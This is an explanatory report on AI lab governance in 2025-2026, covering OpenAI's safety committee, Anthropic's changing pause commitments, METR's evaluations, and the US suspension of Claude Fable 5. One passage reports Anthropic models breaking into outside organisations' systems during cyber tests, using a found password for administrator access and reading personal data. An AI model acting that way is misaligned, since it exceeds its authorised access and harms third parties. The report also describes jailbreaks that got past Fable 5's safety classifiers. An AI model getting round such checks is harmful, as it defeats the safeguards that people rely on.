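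Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a business that has to serve a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. In October 2025, after both had set conditions, Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

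The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is the fullest text on the committee's powers. It confirms that the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

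Kolter, the committee's chair, may attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information its directors receive. This would have helped only partly in 2023, because if a chief executive didn't tell the directors about an unapproved test, Kolter wouldn't learn about it this way either. The committee would have to find out through its own oversight of how OpenAI develops and deploys models.

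In an Associated Press interview published in The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The attorneys general added protection against OpenAI quietly taking those powers away. The memorandum has no expiry date, neither side can end it alone, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes.

| Condition | What the attorneys general receive | What an outsider can check |
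|---|---|---|
| The committee can halt a release | California gets the contract behind the approval right, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The wording of the power, but not how the committee uses it |
| The nonprofit keeps control of the company | California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission; Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes | Little until OpenAI announces a change |
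| At least two directors sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Nothing beyond the public record | The names on the two boards |
| OpenAI pursues its mission | California can meet senior company staff every quarter and nonprofit directors twice a year | A public report at least once a year |

Neither set of conditions requires OpenAI to notify an attorney general before releasing a model, send the safety reports, or disclose that the committee has asked for a delay. California can raise these subjects at the quarterly meetings, and OpenAI has promised to provide timely information about its operations. The state can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the changes that need 21 days' notice, such as a sale of control. The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its terms.

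Outsiders know even less about how the committee uses its power. A week after the agreements, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The two formal requests for delay became public about six months later, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company's head of safety systems explained the decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Toner called the decision a good one in an interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026).

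The conditions satisfied the two attorneys general but not the campaigners who had urged them to block the restructuring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, saw "silver linings" in the committee's power to halt releases and in the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Only evidence of the nonprofit overruling the company would answer his objection, and that would be hard to see because the committee's work is confidential.

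OpenAI had promised to appoint, after approval, a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It did so in September 2026, appointing Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards.

The same assessment says that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the Safety and Security Committee properly, and expresses doubt that it has done so. The memorandum's actual requirement is weaker. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides how much that is if the two disagree. The memorandum sets no minimum number of staff for the committee. California would therefore find it hard to show a court that the committee has too few,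 whereas the number of directors on a board is easy to check.

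## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published safety policy of its kind. Because the promise was voluntary and no attorney general could enforce it, Anthropic was able to rewrite it alone in February 2026. The company has since delayed or halted work several times, each time on terms it set itself.

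### The commitment of 2023

The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each required. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, for example, needed ASL-3 protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's revisions, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't implement a level's safeguards before its models reached that level. The commitment didn't depend on what rivals were doing.

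Anthropic first dropped a smaller promise in the same document. It had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what the next level required. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force had only high-level thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and referred to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic's main list of changes didn't mention that it had dropped the promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

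### Version 3.0 and the lead over competitors

Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. In an appendix, Anthropic says that if it holds a significant lead over its competitors, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has lost the lead. It doesn't promise to pause without such a lead.

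Suppose a new model needs safeguards that will take five months to build, and Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival. The 2023 policy called for a five-month pause. Under version 3.0, the company could resume after three months, with two months of safety work still to do. Version 3.0 would seldom require a long pause, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic also can't be sure how large its lead is, because companies keep their best models to themselves for months.

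Anthropic's main reason for the change was that risk depends on what all developers do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." That puts Anthropic in the position of an objector who can't stop a release. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, because recruits and customers ask them to match it. He concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

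*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post published by Tech Trenches in June 2026, accepts the logic and finds it alarming for that reason. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it. The post doesn't claim that one caused the other, but it objects that the strongest commitment in the industry lasted only until it became a disadvantage. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and version 3.0 releases Anthropic from it in those conditions. But anyone who already doubted that Anthropic would pause while its rivals continued lost little when the promise was withdrawn.

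Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with published Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain goals that Anthropic grades itself on, and periodic Risk Reports. In an outside review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's case. The company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the work alone.

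The blogger Zvi, who had expected little from the series, received the August report more warmly in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He found that Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it had no duty to disclose, and he thought somewhat better of the company for it, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. METR's criticism showed that a report can fail outside review, but neither METR nor a blogger can make Anthropic stop work when that happens.

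### The pauses after the July incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) gives details from the company's later prospectus for investors. The incidents involved four models, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

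At the end of August the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, took on security and safeguard tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet "security exit criteria" before returning to its old job.

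Anthropic didn't stop all training. In August it held that it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards it had listed. An objector would have to believe both that the safeguards are sufficient and that the company will follow them. The break-ins are evidence against the second belief, because a testing partner left the internet connection on when the test instructions required it to be off.

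Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. He thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. A longer pause on the same terms would not have satisfied him, because outsiders could not have predicted when it would start or checked what had changed by the end.

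### How fast Anthropic was moving

While Anthropic was making these changes, METR was studying how much AI had sped up the company's research. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. The pace of research matters for a pause because it determines how long safety staff have between models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of a widely used index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed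 roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, but was much less confident in that number.

Researchers were using the models mostly as assistants, a possibility METR had said the February Risk Report overlooked. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because employees had answered with little thought, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

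The estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Further automation could also raise the rate. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

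Anthropic's technical report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, so someone with access only to released models would have seen less of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. By the end of November, Anthropic had said that it met the threshold, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

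Readers of METR's report couldn't check most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

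His second reason is good if the material explains how to speed up research, but only people who have seen it can judge that. METR has some independence from the company. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it model access and free usage, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

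### The measures of 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced a delay in pretraining, a hold on general releases and a waiting period before a new model could help build its successors. Some reports treated these three measures as one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a single pause in which the company held back its latest model for six weeks. But the six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic hadn't begun to train, and the hold on releases has no fixed length.

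| Measure | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The first stage of training for the next model, moved from November to January | Use and sale of existing models | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its safety and security progress |
| Hold on general release | Release of new frontier models to the general public | Sale of models already released | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
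| 14-day wait | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and safety work with the new model | The passing of 14 days |

Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. It wanted time to protect the next model's weights and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It would also assess major new training methods for safety before using them. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though outsiders can learn little from that figure without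 some idea of how serious the issues were.

The hold on general release is the measure closest to the 2023 promise, because the release must wait for a safeguard. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Outsiders can't tell from that wording what standard the classifiers must meet. He also said the company had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

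Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the companies are. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it would offset little of the acceleration that METR measured. If Anthropic worked at double its earlier pace but made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the earlier pace. To return to the earlier rate by pausing alone, it would have to stop for half the year. The case for a six-week delay therefore depends on the safety work that Anthropic does in that time.

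The 14-day wait is also modest. METR's report listed three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a new model arrives every month or two, the wait keeps each one out of capability research for a quarter to a half of the time until the next arrives. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said it might get longer, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

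He still rejects a full stop. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that companies can do so safely. After reading METR's findings, Zvi thought a catastrophe was likely if AI came to improve itself that quickly, and he noted that the companies could choose to stop or that others could stop them. Both men accept that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but they disagree about whether anyone can manage the result, which checking Anthropic's timeline won't settle.

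Anthropic's worries about competition had some support. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models, Constantin reported. Anthropic can make its next model safer by delaying it, even if no one else does, but the delay gives society more time only if competitors slow down too.

### What the prospectus confirms

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the fullest case against the November delay. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post concludes that outsiders cannot audit any version of the schedule.

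The prospectus is the best public evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, ahead of its initial public offering. In it, the company said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. Under US securities law, buyers in such an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Tech Trenches is hostile to almost everything else in the announcement, but accepts that this gives the statement weight and believes that Anthropic did move something.

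The filing is also relevant to another accusation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous collection of hostile reactions, quotes an X user who said Anthropic had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, as Tech Trenches infers, Anthropic told investors about it before the original November date. That makes it less likely that Anthropic invented an excuse after missing the deadline, but doesn't rule out an excuse, because a company can know in October that it won't be ready in November.

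Neither document gives enough information to work out the exact date. Six weeks before 1 January is 20 November, so a delay of exactly six weeks would put the original start in the last third of November, and a longer delay would put it earlier. The stated reasons also differ slightly, as the prospectus gives only the protection of weights, while the essay adds alignment.

The legal protection for investors doesn't cover everything the public might want to know. A delay of "more than a month" could mean five weeks or five months. The prospectus makes no such statement about whether the new clusters work or what standard the company must meet before training begins. Once the shares began trading on 19 November, investors could also sue over misleading statements in Amodei's essay, but they would usually have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. His promise to extend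 the delay if Anthropic isn't "satisfied" would be particularly hard to challenge in court, because it depends on the company's own opinion.

Investors and the public also want different things from the disclosure. The filing described the delay as a risk to revenue and to Anthropic's competitive position. An investor who sues wants compensation for losses on her shares, so she has little reason to complain that Anthropic resumed training too early unless that lowered the share price.

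### What the embedded evaluators can see

Evaluators inside the company could check much more. In September, Amodei had promised to let outsiders work at Anthropic with access close to an employee's, and on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had begun. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the models' architecture.

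Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, without revealing what was redacted. These terms are better for outsiders than those of the earlier study of Anthropic's pace, which let the company remove any nonpublic information. McCandlish said the earlier study was separate from the embedded work and had begun well before it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

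Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators make narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, was still arranging its role in October. CyberScoop's statement that all of them have "employee-like access" therefore overstates the October terms. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

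Security specialists disagreed about how much the arrangement would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and could not examine every area.

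Krell's objection matters less for the pretraining delay than for the rest of METR's job. To confirm the delay, an evaluator needs the original plan, the date of the decision and the date training starts. One person could check these quickly. The report on the earlier study gave the months in which training runs finished, which shows that METR can obtain such information and that Anthropic will sometimes let METR publish it. Anthropic might still treat an exact start date as a trade secret. METR could then report only whether the dates matched the announcement.

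The 14-day wait requires much more checking. Safety work is exempt, but it's unclear which work counts. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful for building the next one. To check compliance, an evaluator would need a record of which projects used the new model during the two weeks, and would have to judge what each was for. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but doesn't say that anyone will check the two weeks or keep such a record. With six people to cover many projects, METR would probably have to examine a sample.

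METR's access also doesn't give it the power to stop Anthropic. The announced terms concern what METR may see and publish. If METR found in January that the new clusters weren't ready, its report could embarrass Anthropic and alert regulators, but the company could still start training. Anyone who objected would have to rely on management to act on the report.

### Who decides when training resumes

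Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder McCandlish, signs off on the risk assessment before each more powerful training run. According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to elect most of the board. Founders may care more about safety than other shareholders do, and their control makes it harder for investors to force Anthropic to resume training early. It also means that no outside party has to agree before training resumes.

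The pressure to resume is considerable. In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business depends on using its models to build better ones, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also thinks the prospectus means that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants other forms of pacing to apply across the industry. The same filing discloses a delay that is an exception to this stance, which makes it harder to predict whether Anthropic would accept another delay.

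The share price doesn't reliably show what the delay cost. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches took an earlier rise that day to mean that investors didn't regard six weeks as a cost. But it noted that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close for an unrelated reason, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

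Anthropic could make the January decision much easier to check by publishing its conditions before it decides. It might name the systems that must run inside the restricted clusters and the alignment tests that the new training methods must pass. It could set a similar standard for the release hold, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that get past the classifiers. METR could then report whether Anthropic had met each condition, even if the company kept the technical details secret. Adler would have something closer to the predictable pacing he asked for, at least at one company. Critics who think the conditions are too weak would know which ones to dispute before the training run began.

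## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: withheld, released, suspended and restored

The US government forced a delay on Anthropic in June 2026, before the company chose its own delays that autumn. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened one safeguard and made several promises.

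### A model for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability and raises governance questions* reports that the company briefed the American and British governments, published a 244-page account of the model and its tests, and gave access only to a closed network of partners. The partner programme, Project Glasswing, let firms that maintain important software and critical infrastructure find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

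Anthropic's main safeguard at this stage was choosing who could use the model. It said it eventually wanted everyone to have models of this class, but first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them on a less risky Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not one of the partners, quoted this statement on his blog and called the delay "a reasonable trade-off". The statement did not include a test that the safeguards had to pass, so Anthropic was left to judge when it had met its own condition.

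Nine weeks later, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were sufficient for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic attributed the speed to moving staff from other teams and doubling the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch.

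### What Fable 5 blocked

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic said at the launch that the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 was therefore about as good at cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8.

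That result describes users who aren't trying to get around the classifiers. To find out what determined attackers could do, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for jailbreaks. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

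Anthropic disclosed the UK AISI result in its announcement and released the model anyway. It wanted its safeguards to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect an attacker before much harm occurred, but it didn't claim that the safeguards were perfect. To help detect attackers, it also began to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

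### Over-blocking on purpose

The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and requests above 80 are truly dangerous. If it blocks everything above 60, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 30 points can get a dangerous request through by making an 85 look like a 55. If it blocks everything above 40, it catches that disguised request. The jailbreak can still make a 65 look like a 35 and get it through, but that request wasn't dangerous. The lower threshold also blocks every request from honest users that scores between 40 and 60.

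Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected a few professions heavily. Opus 4.8 would answer most of a biologist's questions instead of Fable 5, for example, while a novelist might never notice the classifiers. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the company would block some benign requests at first. She said it wanted to make the model safely available to the general public as soon as it could.

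The over-blocking was strictest in biology. Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it was less sure than with earlier models that this one fell below its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Legitimate and harmful uses are also hard to tell apart, because making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Over-blocking gave most customers earlier access but blocked some legitimate work by biologists.

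On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked topics, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers could not rely on Fable 5.

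The new version of the classifier intervenes 85% less often. Anthropic said that it still generally caught harmful requests, but did not say how many it missed, which an objector would want to know. Loosening a filter deserves at least as much outside testing as tightening one, because a mistake could let dangerous requests through.

Later versions kept the same division. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it adjusted the safety interventions again but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later model that still reroutes many questions on cybersecurity and biology, though professionals whom Anthropic has verified can apply for adjusted safeguards.

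### The order of 12 June

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 just after the launch. Its researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials, who encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

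Reporters disagree about how the subject came up. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon who said Jassy mentioned it during a scheduled call about something else. *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* (Hindustan Times) cites a Politico report that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If Politico is right, officials may already have been looking for weaknesses. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

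On Friday officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow and that they had misunderstood it. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic would have struggled to retrain and test a classifier in that time, so the only practical way to comply was to withdraw the model, which it declined to do. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m.

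A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI Model*. That is consistent with the account of a source familiar with Anthropic, who told Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning that the government considered Fable 5 a national security threat.

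The directive applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. US export law treats giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so the only way to comply immediately was to cut off everyone. Even a passport check at login would have missed many people. Customers had built the models into their own tools, which could pass on requests from foreign staff without anyone logging in to Anthropic's service, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

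The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model. In Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein said that the order was plausible on its face and that such controls could amount to a licensing system. No US law requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model, but for 18 days Anthropic needed one for these two. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic had not published the models' weights and could end access itself.

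### The government's reasons

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern, and the government had presented its evidence only verbally. The government's reasons have to be pieced together from what officials told reporters.

One fear was that the bypass gave the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). The administration also worried that Chinese, Russian or other foreign military and intelligence agencies could misuse such models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This second concern would explain why the order targeted foreigners, though a ban on foreign users would not stop an American criminal from using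 the same jailbreak.

Other complaints concerned Anthropic's conduct. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and that the controls were meant to make it do so. Officials also resented the timing of the release. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary government review of frontier models, and Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later without waiting for the body that might have approved it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible by demanding unhackable LLMs* reports that one official told Axios, "They screwed us." Because the review was voluntary, Anthropic broke no rule by going ahead, but it lost goodwill among the officials who had argued for giving the company a chance.

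### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied with the order and called it a misunderstanding. It accepted that a bypass existed but argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the dispute ended, reports tests of this claim. In those tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

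More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws. In their view, the order took tools away from defenders while Chinese models with published weights were only months behind.

If the tests are right, the reported jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anyone with access to Amazon's report could repeat the tests. But the tests don't address the worry that worse jailbreaks would follow. Amazon had found this one in only a few days, and UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal one. Learning that this bypass was harmless would not have reassured an official who took it as evidence that the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic claimed.

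Anthropic disputed the standard behind that worry. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, and that if one of those justifies a recall, no frontier company can release anything. The Decoder agreed that nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't establish how many failures, or what kinds, should be unacceptable, and neither side had settled that before the launch.

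The classifiers' safety margin made the disagreement worse. In Anthropic's view, the bypass had let through only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution and that are unlikely to do harm. Outsiders see a request that the safeguard should have stopped and didn't. To accept that the failure was minor, they have to trust the company's judgement about which requests are actually dangerous.

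### Partial approval, then a new classifier

Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June to discuss the suspension, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models Fable 5* (2026) notes that the letter did not extend this permission to Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the approval covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

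The government thus allowed the version without cybersecurity filters to return before the version with them. This order makes sense if officials thought users were easier to assess than classifiers. They could quickly review a list of named American organisations, but a filter on a model open to hundreds of millions of unknown users has to stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure the classifier's success against jailbreaks in general.

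Even for that technique, persistence might help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In reality the attempts would not be independent, and repeated attempts give Anthropic's monitors more chances to notice. The better classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which inconveniences programmers to fix a problem that Anthropic considered minor.

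CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI was well placed to persuade the government because it belongs to the department that had imposed the order and could lift it.

But the verdict comes from Anthropic, which doesn't say how many times the testers tried, how often they succeeded or how long they had. It also appears to cover both the old and new safeguards. If CAISI thought the old ones were extraordinarily strong too, its tests support Anthropic's claim that the order was unnecessary, and they don't explain why the department approved the model on 30 June but not on 12 June. Comparing how often each version failed would help to show what the new classifier added.

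### What the government checked and what Anthropic promised

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Frenkel and Swanson describe his letter and report that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

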